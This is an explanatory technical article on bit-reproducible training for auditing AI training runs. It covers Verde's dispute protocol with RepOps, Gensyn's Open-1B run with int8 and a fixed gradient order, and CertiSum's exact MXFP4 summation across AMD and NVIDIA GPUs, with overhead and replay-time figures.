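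All these overheads are relative to FP32 training. The slowdown is much larger for a developer who would otherwise train in BF16. At the A100's peak speeds, FP32 takes 16 times as long as BF16, so with its 67% overhead RepOps would take about 27 times as long as BF16. Real training runs stay well below peak speed, so the actual ratio would probably be smaller. Arun and colleagues argue that low-precision training would offset RepOps' higher overhead compared with the rounding log, but they did not test low-precision training.

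### From a disputed run to a disputed operator

In Verde, a client pays at least two parties, here called the trainer and the auditor, to run the whole job. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power, such as the client, decides between them. The referee knows the model, the initial weights and the training data. It accepts the correct result if at least one party is honest, but may accept a wrong one if both are dishonest. Arun and colleagues also warn of faults that affect both parties, for example because they rent the same data centre.

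For Llama-1B on an A100, two runs with RepOps together take about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary FP32 run. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself.

The dispute procedure first looks for the training step where the parties diverged, using checkpoints at ever finer intervals. In a run of 100,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per round, the disputed interval shrinks from 5,000 steps to 250, then to 12 or 13 and finally to one. With N checkpoints per round, the parties rerun at most this share of the training:

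1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

Storing more checkpoints saves computation but takes more space. To resume training exactly, a party needs the weights and the two values Adam keeps for each weight. For an 8-billion-parameter model in FP32, including Adam's values triples the storage, from 640 GB to 1.9 TB with 20 checkpoints and from 3.2 TB to 9.6 TB with 100.

Hashing also takes time, measured at 15 seconds for a model of this size. At that rate, 100 hashes take 25 minutes, and hashing after each of the 100,000 steps would take 17 days, although the parties can hash while training continues.

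Rerunning the whole disputed step would require the referee to have the model's full state and enough memory to train it, so Verde narrows the dispute further, to a single operation. It represents the training step as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each connection carries a tensor (an array of numbers) between nodes. The graph includes the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. Its nodes are in a fixed order, each after the nodes whose results it uses.

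Both parties rerun the step and write a record for each node. The record contains the operator and its settings, the node's connections, and a hash of each input and output tensor. Each party hashes each record and sends the referee the sequence of hashes. The referee finds the first position where the two sequences differ.

A dishonest party could send records of a different calculation at this stage. To prevent this, Verde defines the checkpoint hash as the root of a Merkle tree over the record hashes of the latest step. The referee recomputes the root from the sequence of hashes and rejects the sequence if the root does not match the party's earlier checkpoint hash.

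### What the referee has to compute

The two parties now reveal their full records for the first disputed node. If the operator or its connections differ, the referee compares them with the model the client specified. This check would catch a trainer who left out a normalization, for example, without the referee doing any arithmetic.

If the parties' hashes of an input differ, the referee checks where the input came from. If it is a weight from the checkpoint at the start of the step, which both parties accept, each party must prove that its hash belongs to the checkpoint's hash tree by supplying the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, this takes ten hashes, and only the honest party can supply a valid set. If the input came from an earlier node in the same step, the correct hash is in that node's record, which both parties already agree on.

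If the parties agree on the operation and the hashes of its inputs but not on the hash of its output, the referee has to run the operation itself. It obtains the input tensors, checks them against the agreed hashes, computes the output and compares its hash with the two claimed hashes. This comparison only works if the referee's chip returns the same bits as an honest party's, which is why Verde needs RepOps.

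The largest operator in most language models is the multiplication of queries and keys in attention. Arun and colleagues suggest splitting it into matrix-vector products, each taking dozens of megabytes. They estimate that the referee would use about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

The fixed order would let the parties narrow the dispute further. If they hashed the entries of an output separately, the referee could settle a dispute over a matrix multiplication by recomputing one entry, a sum of perhaps 4,096 products. This could help if the referee is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, because Ethereum has no native floating-point arithmetic and a contract there would have to emulate each operation. Arun and colleagues leave this to future work, and their benchmarks cover the operators but not a complete dispute.

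*TAO* also narrows disputes to one operator but does not require identical bits, because that would mean giving up the vendors' tuned kernels and redesigning parallel sums by hand. It accepts any output within an error limit for that operator. Its software settings added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B in FP32. No simulated attack stayed within the limits measured on real GPUs, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when the limits were calculated from worst-case rounding.

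However, enforcing the measured limits requires a committee with an honest majority, whereas Verde needs only one honest party. The attack tests also covered only inference. In training, any permitted error enters the weights and carries over to the next step, so a dishonest trainer might exploit the tolerance thousands of times. Requiring identical bits is therefore safer for auditing a long run, if the parties can accept the overhead.

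### Where a fixed order is not enough

The inner loop of a matrix multiplication repeats sum = sum + a × b. Even with a fixed order, the result can depend on whether a chip fuses the multiplication and the addition or rounds between them. RepDL allows compilers to fuse the two. Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to 8-bit integers, Apple's GPUs and clusters, and their version forbids fusing. Gensyn's current documentation, however, describes fused operations. Either convention works if all parties follow it, so the trainer has to record the exact version of the library.

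Allowing fusion alone may not be enough to make results match, because in a × b + c × d the compiler can fuse the addition with either product, and the two results can differ. Chips must also handle subnormal numbers the same way. Apple's GPUs discard them, so Donaghy and colleagues make all other chips discard them too.

Software can impose such conventions only on operations it can control, and it cannot control the rounding inside a tensor core. Suppose the tensor cores of two chips add 100, 0.06 and 0.06 in a single step. One keeps one decimal place of each term and cuts off the rest, so it returns 100.0. The other keeps two decimal places and gets 100.12, or 100.1 after rounding to four digits. Fixing the order of the terms does not remove this difference, because the order is already the same on both chips.

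The 2025 version of RepOps therefore supports only IEEE 754-compliant FP32 arithmetic, which it runs on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Arun and colleagues note that compliant FP16 arithmetic is less common. Xie and colleagues, whose library is also limited to FP32, describe low-precision arithmetic on tensor cores as non-standard and hope that manufacturers will standardise it.

That version also guarantees matching results only if each party uses a single GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, a GPU with 80 GB can hold the weights, gradients and optimizer values of at most 5 billion parameters, before counting the layer outputs. Larger models need several GPUs, and the parties would also have to fix the order in which those GPUs combine their results.

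## Open-1B: a full pretraining run that others can replay

Arun and colleagues left training across several GPUs to future work. In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using a newer version of RepOps on 48 H100s and mostly 8-bit integer arithmetic. It designed the run so that anyone can replay its steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple GPU, or x86 or ARM processor and get the same bits.

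Developers of open-source models such as OLMo already publish their weights, data and recipe. But rounding differences between chips prevent outsiders from checking that the developers followed the recipe. Donaghy and colleagues therefore also released a hash of the training state after every step, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and an audit program that replays steps and compares the hashes.

### Integers on the tensor cores

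Integer arithmetic avoids rounding inside tensor cores because integer sums are exact. An 8-bit integer (int8) is a whole number from −128 to 127, and a 32-bit integer can hold the exact sum of more than 131,000 int8 products. In Open-1B's linear layers, the longest sums should have 16,384 terms, one for each token that a GPU processes at a time, so the tensor cores can add the products in any order and return the same total.

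To use int8, the program divides each number by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Suppose the weights are 0.034 and −0.018 with a step of 0.01, and the inputs are 1.26 and 0.51 with a step of 0.1. The weights become 3 and −2, and the inputs become 13 and 5. The tensor core computes 3 × 13 − 2 × 5 = 29, and multiplying by both steps gives 0.029. The exact answer is about 0.034, so int8 loses accuracy, but every chip makes the same error.

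Open-1B uses int8 for the linear layers in both the forward and the backward pass, and for multiplying the attention weights by the value vectors. It sums the gradient of the attention queries, for which fast kernels usually use atomic additions, in a 64-bit fixed-point total. This total is in effect a large integer, so the order of the additions does not change the result there either. The attention scores, normalizations, loss, word embeddings and output layer stay in floating point, where RepOps fixes the order of every sum.

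### Conventions that every chip can follow

The floating-point operations also have to round identically on every chip. RepOps forbids fused multiply-adds and makes every chip discard subnormals, as Apple's GPUs do. One setting replaces subnormal results with zero, and another treats subnormal inputs as zero. Both are needed because, with only the first, a chip could still compute with a subnormal number that it reads from memory. Throughout, Donaghy and colleagues make every chip match the least capable one.

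To compute averages, the training cluster and the replay also multiply by the same precomputed reciprocals. NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal instead of dividing, which can change the last place of the result unless the divisor is a power of two. For most of the run, Open-1B averaged over six small batches per GPU and over six machines, so both divisors could otherwise have caused mismatches.

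Random numbers require a different generator. An NVIDIA GPU normally spreads the drawing of random numbers over thousands of parallel lanes, and the number of lanes affects which number ends up where. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and the position:

r_i = f(seed, i).

Open-1B's initial weights come from Philox, a random number generator in which no draw depends on an earlier one. A processor that computes the numbers one by one therefore fills an array with the same values as a GPU that computes thousands at once. The model uses no dropout, so the only other randomness is in the order of the data.

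### One data order for any cluster

Data loaders usually shuffle separately on each GPU, so changing the number of GPUs changes the batches. Donaghy and colleagues instead define a single sequence of text windows, W_0, W_1, W_2 and so on, before dividing the data among GPUs. Each window has 4,097 tokens, so that each of the first 4,096 has a next token to predict.

The training seed and the list of data files determine the whole sequence of documents. One random generator chooses the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. Other generators shuffle the files of each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds depend on the source's name, which Open-1B hashes with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash of a name changes from one process to the next.

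The GPUs then take windows in turn. In a cluster of R GPUs, GPU r processes window W_m if m mod R = r. Window 50 goes to GPU 2 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 18 in a cluster of 32, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

### Adding the gradients in a fixed order

For most of the run, each step used 1,152 windows. Each GPU processed four windows at a time, so a step consisted of 288 of these small batches (microbatches), six per GPU. The GPUs were in six machines (nodes) of eight each. The cluster therefore had to add gradients over the six microbatches on each GPU, the eight GPUs in each node, and the six nodes.

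NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, adds gradients between GPUs in an order that depends on the cluster's layout, so an auditor using a single device could not reproduce that order. Donaghy and colleagues replaced both sums.

Within a node, each GPU is responsible for one eighth of the weights. The GPUs first send one another the gradients for those shares, which involves no arithmetic. Each GPU then sums the eight sets of gradients for its share, always in order of GPU number. Between nodes, GPUs with the same share exchange totals in pairs. Nodes 0 and 1 combine their totals, as do nodes 2 and 3, and then the pairs combine theirs.

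The replay does the work of all these GPUs one after another. The next table follows the gradient of one weight through two nodes, with two GPUs per node and two microbatches per GPU. To make the rounding visible, suppose the arithmetic keeps only three significant digits.

| GPU replayed | Gradients from its two microbatches | Their average | Running sum for the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0, GPU 0 | 120 and 80 | 100 | 100 |
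| Node 0, GPU 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| Node 1, GPU 0 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Node 1, GPU 1 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

After the second row, the replay halves the sum to average over the node's two GPUs and stores the result, 50.0. After the fourth row, it halves 0.8 to get 0.4. It then adds the two nodes' averages, 50.0 + 0.4 = 50.4, and halves the sum to get 25.2. The cluster performs the same additions on four GPUs and also gets 25.2.

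An auditor who added the four averages in a row would round to 100 every time and get 25.0. The exact answer is 25.3. A more accurate sum would not help, because the auditor has to reproduce the trainer's rounding errors too.

Four GPUs in a single node would also have produced 25.0, because they would have added the four averages in a row. The gradients therefore depend on the size of the cluster, even though the data order does not. If a trainer moves a run to a different number of GPUs, it has to record the new layout, and the auditor has to replay it. Open-1B used the same 48-GPU layout throughout.

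With more nodes, memory becomes a problem because each full gradient in FP32 takes 6.4 GB. The replay therefore merges two totals as soon as they cover the same number of nodes, like carrying in binary addition. For eight nodes, it stores at most four totals at once instead of eight, and it can move those it is not using to disk.

With six nodes, a group of four and a group of two remain to be added at the end. The paper adds such leftover groups starting with the largest in its text, but starting with the smallest in its pseudocode. This makes no difference for Open-1B, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point. With seven nodes, three groups would remain and the order could change the sum, so an auditor would need to know which order the cluster used.

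The replay uses the averaged gradient to update the weights, then compares the hash of the new state with the published one. On two occasions, an unusually large gradient made the training program skip five updates, so a replay has to skip them too.

### Seven times the running time

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a fast baseline, which ran the same model in BF16 under PyTorch with its compiler on. The table gives throughput without hashing, in thousands of tokens per second.

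| Nodes (8 H100s each) | PyTorch BF16 | RepOps BF16 | RepOps int8 | PyTorch BF16 / RepOps int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 |

On one node, reproducible BF16 training took 12.2 times as long as the PyTorch baseline. Int8 reduced the ratio to 6.8, and it fell to 5.2 on six nodes. The drop on six nodes came from the cluster's slow network, which slowed PyTorch proportionally more because PyTorch spends less time computing. On a faster network, the ratio would probably stay closer to 6.8.

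RepOps int8 ran at about 5% of the GPUs' BF16 peak of about 1,000 trillion operations per second, against 27% to 41% for PyTorch. The H100's int8 peak is twice as high, so the int8 kernels reached only about 2.5% of it. RepOps BF16 reached about 33 trillion operations per second on each GPU, roughly half the peak of the H100's ordinary FP32 units. These kernels probably avoid the tensor cores, which would explain much of the gap with PyTorch.

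Hashing added about six seconds to every step because the program first copied the training state from the GPUs to the host processor. That was 5% of the running time on one node and 21% on six. With hashing, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, which is 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. This figure reflects the audited run's slowdown better than the factor of about five in the paper's summary. Training took 27.8 days, including about 5.5 for hashing, while the PyTorch baseline would have taken about four days. Gensyn plans to hash on the GPU, which should remove nearly all of the delay from hashing.

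The fixed order also slowed communication between nodes. The next table shows the time to add 804 MB of gradients per GPU across nodes.

| Nodes | Fixed order | NCCL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 s | 0.49 s | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.22 s | 0.77 s | 1.59 |
| 6 | 2.82 s | 0.80 s | 3.54 |

NCCL passes small pieces around a ring, so its time hardly grows with the number of nodes. The paired exchange sends all 804 MB in every round. Two nodes need one round and four need two, at about 0.6 seconds each. Six nodes need extra rounds for the leftover pair because six is not a power of two. At 0.6 seconds per round, eight nodes would need three rounds and about 1.8 seconds, which is less than six nodes took. The whole step took 28 seconds, so even the slow exchange took little time compared with the kernels.

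### What int8 did to the model

Donaghy and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data in PyTorch BF16. After 400 billion tokens, that model's training loss was about 0.2 nats lower than Open-1B's. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so Open-1B typically gave the correct token a probability about 18% lower than the PyTorch model did.

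Open-1B's learning curve suggests that this is a substantial loss. On text held out from training, its loss L fell roughly as

L = 3.44 × T^(−0.050),

where T is the number of training tokens in billions. The final value was 2.58. On this curve, lowering it by 0.2 would take about (2.58 / 2.38)^20 ≈ 5 times as many tokens.

Int8 may therefore have been a poor choice. With hashing included, reproducible BF16 would have processed about 250 billion tokens in the time Open-1B took to process 400 billion. If the BF16 model's loss followed a curve of the same shape, it would have been about 2.44 at that point, well below 2.58. This is a rough estimate, and the two runs differed in software as well as precision. But a developer who wants the best auditable model for a given budget should test both formats.

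Open-1B scored 50.1 on OLMES, a collection of ten standard tests, and OLMo 2 1B scored 61.5. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens, so the comparison does not separate the effect of int8 from the effect of using less data.

Int8 also caused two instabilities in training that Gensyn had to fix before the final run. In one attempt, the gradients began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. The int8 version of attention's backward pass returned zero for the gradient of the queries, and a learned scaling factor grew to compensate. Donaghy and colleagues rescaled the gradients and removed the learned factor. The released run computes attention's backward pass in BF16.

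The other problem appeared after about 2,000 training steps, when gradients in the first block of the network exceeded 1,000. The program had been learning the step size of each int8 conversion along with the weights. Adam makes updates of similar size whether gradients are large or small, so weak but consistent gradients could push a step size steadily upwards. If the weights are around 0.015 and the step size grows to 0.05, typical weights round to 0. The rounding errors then distort the gradients, which makes the problem worse.

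Gensyn stopped learning the step size and recomputed it from the weights before every step:

step size = 2 × (mean size of the weights) / √127.

For weights with a mean size of 0.015, this gives a step of about 0.0027, so a typical weight is five or six steps from zero. The recomputation added 2% to the time per step, whereas giving up int8 would have added about 70%. Stochastic rounding, a common alternative, rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out. In an auditable run, these random choices would also have to come from a counter-based generator.

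### How long a replay takes

An auditor with one H100 can expect about an eighth of the speed of a full node, or 5,260 tokens per second without hashing. Most steps contain 4,718,592 tokens, so one takes

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds,

or about 15 minutes. Gensyn used smaller batches at the start and larger ones at the end, which changes the time as follows.

| Part of the run | Steps | Tokens per step | One step on one H100 | 100 steps |
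|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 billion tokens | about 1,270 | 3.1 million | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Up to 360 billion | about 75,450 | 4.7 million | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Last 40 billion | about 4,240 | 9.4 million | 30 minutes | 50 hours |

Hashing could add most of a minute to each step if the device has to hash all eight shares of the state one after another. The weights, Adam's stored values and one gradient take up about 22.5 GB, so many consumer GPUs would have to keep part of this in main memory.

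Donaghy and colleagues give no replay times for laptops or ordinary processors. The speeds they report imply that most steps require about 5 × 10^16 operations. A processor that sustains a trillion operations per second would need roughly 15 hours to replay one such step.

These times apply only to a step that begins at a published checkpoint. To check step 30,060, for example, an auditor has to load checkpoint 30,000 and replay 60 steps, which takes 15 hours on an H100. The published hashes cover the states before and after step 30,060, but the auditor cannot recover weights from a hash. Checking a randomly chosen step means replaying 50 or 51 steps on average, which takes about 13 hours.

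The extra work is useful because the auditor can compare hashes after every step and so certifies all 60. The hashes also show the step at which any mismatch arose. The practical unit of an audit is therefore a whole interval of 100 steps, from one checkpoint to the next. The run has 810 of these intervals. One H100 would need about 2.4 years to replay them all, but 810 auditors with an H100 each could finish in about two days.

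Auditors could also share intermediate states. Someone who has replayed the run up to step 30,059 could send the resulting 16 GB of weights and Adam values to a second auditor, who would then replay only step 30,060. The second auditor would not have to trust the first, because they would check the state against the published hash before using it. Gensyn could have made this sharing unnecessary by publishing every state, but that would have taken 1.3 petabytes of storage instead of about 13 terabytes.

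### Who has checked the run

Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments, each starting from an earlier checkpoint. The company compared the hashes of the steps it had to repeat, which tested whether the cluster reproduces its own results but not whether other chips match them.

Donaghy and colleagues describe how to replay steps on other chips but report no results from doing so. They also do not say how many steps outsiders have certified, and there seems to be no public count as of October 2026. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, its network runs prediction markets that pay trading fees and relies on reproducible inference to settle those markets. Independent replays on several kinds of chip would therefore add considerably to the evidence.

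Outsiders also appear unable to inspect RepOps's source code. Donaghy and colleagues list the library among their contributions but call it proprietary in their conclusion. Gensyn's code repository for its inference tool, which uses RepOps, includes part of the source under an open licence but provides the compiler and the reproducible operators as binaries. Gensyn's page about Verde links to a public repository called repops-demo, which appears from its name to be a demonstration of the earlier version.

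Closed kernels weaken the audit because the trainer and the auditor run the same software. If a kernel computed something other than the declared operation, the training run and the replay would contain the same error, and their hashes would match. Auditors can check individual kernels against their own calculations, which would reveal large errors but could miss small ones that look like rounding. RepDL, a library by Xie and colleagues, is open source, so auditors can read its code, but it supports only FP32.

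Auditors also depend on Gensyn to keep the right version of its kernels available. Gensyn warns users of its inference tool that version 0.6.0 changed the output bits of one normalization kernel, so some results from version 0.5.0 may no longer pass verification. A similar change to the kernels behind Open-1B would make honest training steps fail verification, and auditors could not rebuild the old version themselves without the source code.

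## CertiSum: exact sums that come out the same in any order

The int8 layers of Open-1B did not need a fixed order of addition, because adding integers involves no rounding. CertiSum, the 4-bit training method by Rhyner and colleagues, applies the same idea to floating-point numbers. If no addition in a sum rounds, every grouping gives the exact total, and rounding that total once by an agreed rule gives the same bits on every chip. The trainer and the auditor can then add in whatever order suits their machines, without a rounding log.

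This is especially useful for tensor cores and for matrix cores, AMD's equivalent. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) cites tests in which tensor cores kept 24 bits during a sum on the V100, 25 on the A100 and 26 on the H100. The paper's own tests show that AMD's MI100 adds FP16 products in groups of four and BF16 products in groups of two, with no rounding inside a group. It concludes that software cannot make such units agree. This is true when the chips round during a sum, but the different widths don't affect a sum that fits into all of them.

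### Earlier ways to sum without rounding

One solution is an accumulator wide enough for any input. FP64 covers more than 600 orders of magnitude, so the mathematician Ulrich Kulisch proposed 4,288 bits for an exact dot product. *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016) describes how the ExBLAS library combines such long accumulators with a faster first stage. This stage relies on the fact that the rounding error of an addition is itself a floating-point number, so a program can compute and keep it. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.123 gives 100 and an error of 0.123, which together equal the exact sum. Each GPU thread keeps a few such numbers and moves whatever they cannot hold into a long accumulator.

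ExBLAS took up to 12 times as long as ordinary FP64 matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU and up to 16 times as long on an AMD one. Iakymchuk and colleagues used their own kernel as the baseline, which is slower than NVIDIA's library. They report no slowdown for adding up a long list of numbers, because the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so it leaves fewer units idle.

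ReproBLAS, described in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020), stores each sum in only six FP64 numbers. It cuts every number into slices at fixed positions and adds up each position separately. For example, if 123.456, 0.789 and −123 are cut at the decimal point, the whole-number slices add up to 0 and the fractional slices to 1.245, in any order. The slices are short enough for FP64 to add many of them exactly. ReproBLAS discards slices far below the largest number, so its total can be slightly wrong, but the error is the same in every order. The method takes about nine floating-point and three bitwise operations per number, compared with one addition for an ordinary sum. Tensor cores can only multiply and add, so a GPU would have to do this work on its slower general units.

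Both libraries do the extra work for every sum. CertiSum looks for sums that the fast hardware already computes exactly and does extra work only for the others.

### Blocks of 32 four-bit numbers

CertiSum uses MXFP4, which the MI350X and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply directly. Each 4-bit MXFP4 element is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 32 elements shares an 8-bit power-of-two scale, so each value takes 4.25 bits on average.

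Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.047 and the scale is 2^−7, or 0.0078125. Dividing by the scale gives 6.016, which rounds to 6. Two other values in the block, 0.02 and 0.003, become 2.56 and 0.384 and round to 3 and 0.5. The chip then calculates with 0.046875, 0.0234375 and 0.00390625. Exact summation adds the products without further error before the final rounding, but it does not restore the accuracy already lost.

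Chips usually add MXFP4 products in FP32, which has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. The products have so few significant bits that many of their sums fit into those 24.

### When FP32 is already exact

Twice an MXFP4 element is an integer of at most 12. To compare elements from different blocks, Rhyner and colleagues express a whole row of a matrix in one unit, half the smallest scale of any block in the row that contains a non-zero value. The elements of two rows become integers a_k and b_k, and the dot product of the rows is a sum of integers a_k b_k in a common unit. FP32 adds them exactly in any order if

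T = |a_1 b_1| + |a_2 b_2| + … + |a_K b_K| < 2^24 = 16,777,216.

Each partial sum is a whole number of units no larger than T, whichever products the chip adds first, and FP32 can represent every integer up to 2^24. The test adds absolute values because positive and negative products can cancel, which could make the final sum small even though an earlier partial sum was too large to be exact. The common unit must also lie between 2^−126 and 2^103 to keep the values within FP32's normal range.

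For example, suppose one row contains 1.5 and −24, from blocks with scales 1 and 8, and the other contains 4 and 12, from blocks with scales 1 and 2. The unit is 0.5 for both rows, so the integers are (3, −48) and (8, 24). Their products are 24 and −1,152, and T is 1,176, far below the limit. The sum is −1,128 units of 0.25, or −282.

The next table shows the worst case for a sum of 4,096 products, in which every element has the largest possible size.

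| Largest scale in each row, relative to the smallest | Largest product, in units | 4,096 such products | Always exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 589,824 | Yes |
| 2 | 576 | 2,359,296 | Yes |
| 4 | 2,304 | 9,437,184 | Yes |
| 8 | 9,216 | 37,748,736 | No |

The last total is slightly too high because at least one block in each row must have the smaller scale, but the true worst case is still about 37 million. With equal scales, even a sum of 116,000 products would pass.

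Real values are rarely so extreme. Rhyner and colleagues examined the matrix products in 200 training steps of Qwen3-8B-Base on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. For 99.2% of the outputs, 24 bits were enough for exact addition in any order. They expect 24 bits to be enough less often for 8-bit MX formats. In the E4M3 variant, an element can be 229,376 times the smallest non-zero one, so a single product can be about 3,000 times the 24-bit limit.

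*FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) uses the same limit of 2^24 to build FP64 matrix products from exact 4-bit ones. Its method guarantees exactness in advance by capping the length of each sum based on the largest values it could contain. CertiSum checks the actual values, so it can accept many sums that a worst-case rule would reject.

### Testing millions of sums cheaply

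Calculating T directly would take as many multiplications as the matrix product itself. CertiSum instead computes three statistics for each row while it converts the row to MXFP4: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). They give an upper bound on T:

T ≤ min(L_a M_b, M_a L_b, √(Q_a Q_b)).

For the rows (3, −48) and (8, 24), the three expressions are 1,224, 1,536 and about 1,217. The smallest is 3% above the true value of 1,176. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices produces 16.8 million outputs. The statistics of 8,192 rows are enough to test them all, and each test takes a few operations instead of 4,096 multiplications.

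If an output fails this test, CertiSum can apply the same bounds to each block of 32 elements and add up the results, which gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. If the output still fails, CertiSum removes all the minus signs and multiplies the rows again on the fast hardware, which gives T itself.

This last calculation may round, but rounding cannot let through a sum that should fail. If T is at least 2^24, some partial sum reaches at least 2^24 units, a number FP32 represents exactly. The remaining terms are positive or zero, so neither adding them nor rounding can bring the total back below it. CertiSum also accounts for rounding the result to BF16.

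### Recomputing the other outputs

CertiSum recomputes any output that fails every test, even though it may be correct. It can split the sum into pieces that pass. In the worst case from the table, with a factor of eight, four pieces of 1,024 products would each total at most 9.4 million units. The fast hardware could add each piece exactly, and CertiSum would combine the four results as integers. It can also add the products in FP64, where the limit is 2^53 units instead of 2^24. If neither method is certain to be exact, CertiSum uses an integer of eighteen 32-bit words, which is wide enough for nearly any MXFP4 sum.

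In the forward pass, CertiSum sent 89% to 99% of the linear layers' outputs to the fast kernels and had to recompute fewer than 1% of those. But it skips the fast kernels for calculations where the test rarely succeeds, including attention and nearly all weight gradients. These go directly to the exact methods and account for 46% to 68% of the arithmetic in matrix products. The 99.2% figure therefore overstates how much of a training step runs at full speed.

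### Combining results from several GPUs

Even if each GPU computes its partial sum exactly, the final result can depend on the order of addition if the GPUs round before combining their sums. Suppose one GPU has a partial sum of 2^24 + 1 and another has −2^24. FP32 cannot represent the first exactly, so it rounds to 2^24 and the combined result is 0 instead of 1. A single GPU that added the same products in a different order could get 1. CertiSum therefore keeps partial sums as exact integers, or as FP64 numbers with enough precision to hold them exactly, and rounds only after combining all of them.

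The GPUs must also start from the same products, which depend on the block scales. If a block of 32 values were split across two GPUs and each chose a scale for its own half, the half with smaller values could get a finer scale and round differently. CertiSum defines the blocks by their position in the whole matrix, and the boundaries between GPUs must fall on multiples of 32.

In averaging, the division by the number of tokens has to come after the merge, unless that number is a power of two. Dividing each GPU's gradient before adding would round each one separately.

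With these rules, an auditor can use a different number of GPUs from the trainer without copying the trainer's layout. An auditor of Open-1B, by contrast, has to add gradients in the same order as the original training run, which used 48 GPUs in six machines.

### Attention, exponentials and the optimizer

In attention, the running maximum of the scores depends on how a kernel divides the text into blocks, so CertiSum replaces it with a fixed reference for each word. This reference is the larger of two block scales, one from the first block and one from the block that contains the word. CertiSum then leaves out earlier blocks whose scale is far below the reference. The reference is the same however the GPUs divide the text, so they always leave out the same blocks.

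CertiSum computes the two sums in the attention formula exactly, merges them across GPUs and rounds only their quotient. Suppose the sums are 7 and 3, and the quotient 7/3 must be rounded to one decimal place. The candidates are 2.3 and 2.4, and their midpoint is 2.35. Since 7 is less than 2.35 × 3 = 7.05, the quotient is below the midpoint and rounds to 2.3. The comparison uses exact numbers, so every chip produces the same result.

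The exponentials in these sums could still differ between chips, but CertiSum immediately rounds each one to a coarse 4-bit element, and only that element has to match. On the NVIDIA GPU, the program finds the element by comparing the input with fixed thresholds. On the AMD GPU, it uses the built-in exponential, which Rhyner and colleagues certified to give the same elements for every input that can occur.

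Both chips read the same lookup tables for the encoding of word positions and the activation function. The loss uses a correctly rounded exponential and logarithms computed on the host processor, and the optimizer's operations use explicit rounding. Sums outside the 4-bit matrix products, such as the one that gives the overall size of the gradient, also need either an exact merge or a fixed order.

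### The same training state on AMD and NVIDIA

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps of 4,096 tokens on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200, starting from the same weights. They trained on web text, then repeated the experiment with program code. With CertiSum, the losses and tensor fingerprints matched between the two accelerators at every step, and the final weights and optimizer values had the same hashes.

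A baseline with each vendor's own MXFP4 multiplication and a standard attention kernel gave different losses from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest was 20%. The baseline used the same lookup tables, loss and optimizer as CertiSum, so these differences must have started in the matrix products or attention.

The runs also matched when four GPUs from either vendor shared the work. This was an easy test because the GPUs divided up whole outputs and attention heads, so they did not have to combine partial sums. Even the baseline gave the same losses on one and four GPUs from the same vendor.

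A harder test, on AMD only, changed the layout every 40 steps. Training moved from one GPU to four with data parallelism, then to two with each text split between them (context parallelism), then to four with tensor parallelism, then to two with data parallelism. CertiSum's losses at all 200 steps, and its saved weights and optimizer values, matched those of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. A version without exact sums diverged at the first step after the first change, and its loss later differed by up to 4.2%.

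These results are good evidence that the method works on both chips and that merging works on AMD. But no test combined a change of vendor with a sum split between GPUs, which is what an auditor with a smaller machine from another vendor would need. The runs were also very short. Those comparing vendors covered about 820,000 tokens each, while Open-1B trained on 400 billion.

### The price of exactness

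CertiSum's overhead depends strongly on the baseline. Compared with a version of the same program that uses MXFP4 without exact sums, it lengthened a training step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs and by 15.4% to 77.3% for smaller ones. The table gives some of the timings on MI350X GPUs, and its last three columns show CertiSum's time as a multiple of each baseline's.

| Model and layout | Tokens per step | CertiSum, ms per step | Non-exact MXFP4 | BF16 | Deterministic BF16 |
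|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU | 16,384 | 823 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 GPUs, tensor parallel | 16,384 | 562 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 GPUs, data parallel | 65,536 | 1,024 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 GPUs, tensor parallel | 16,384 | 992 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
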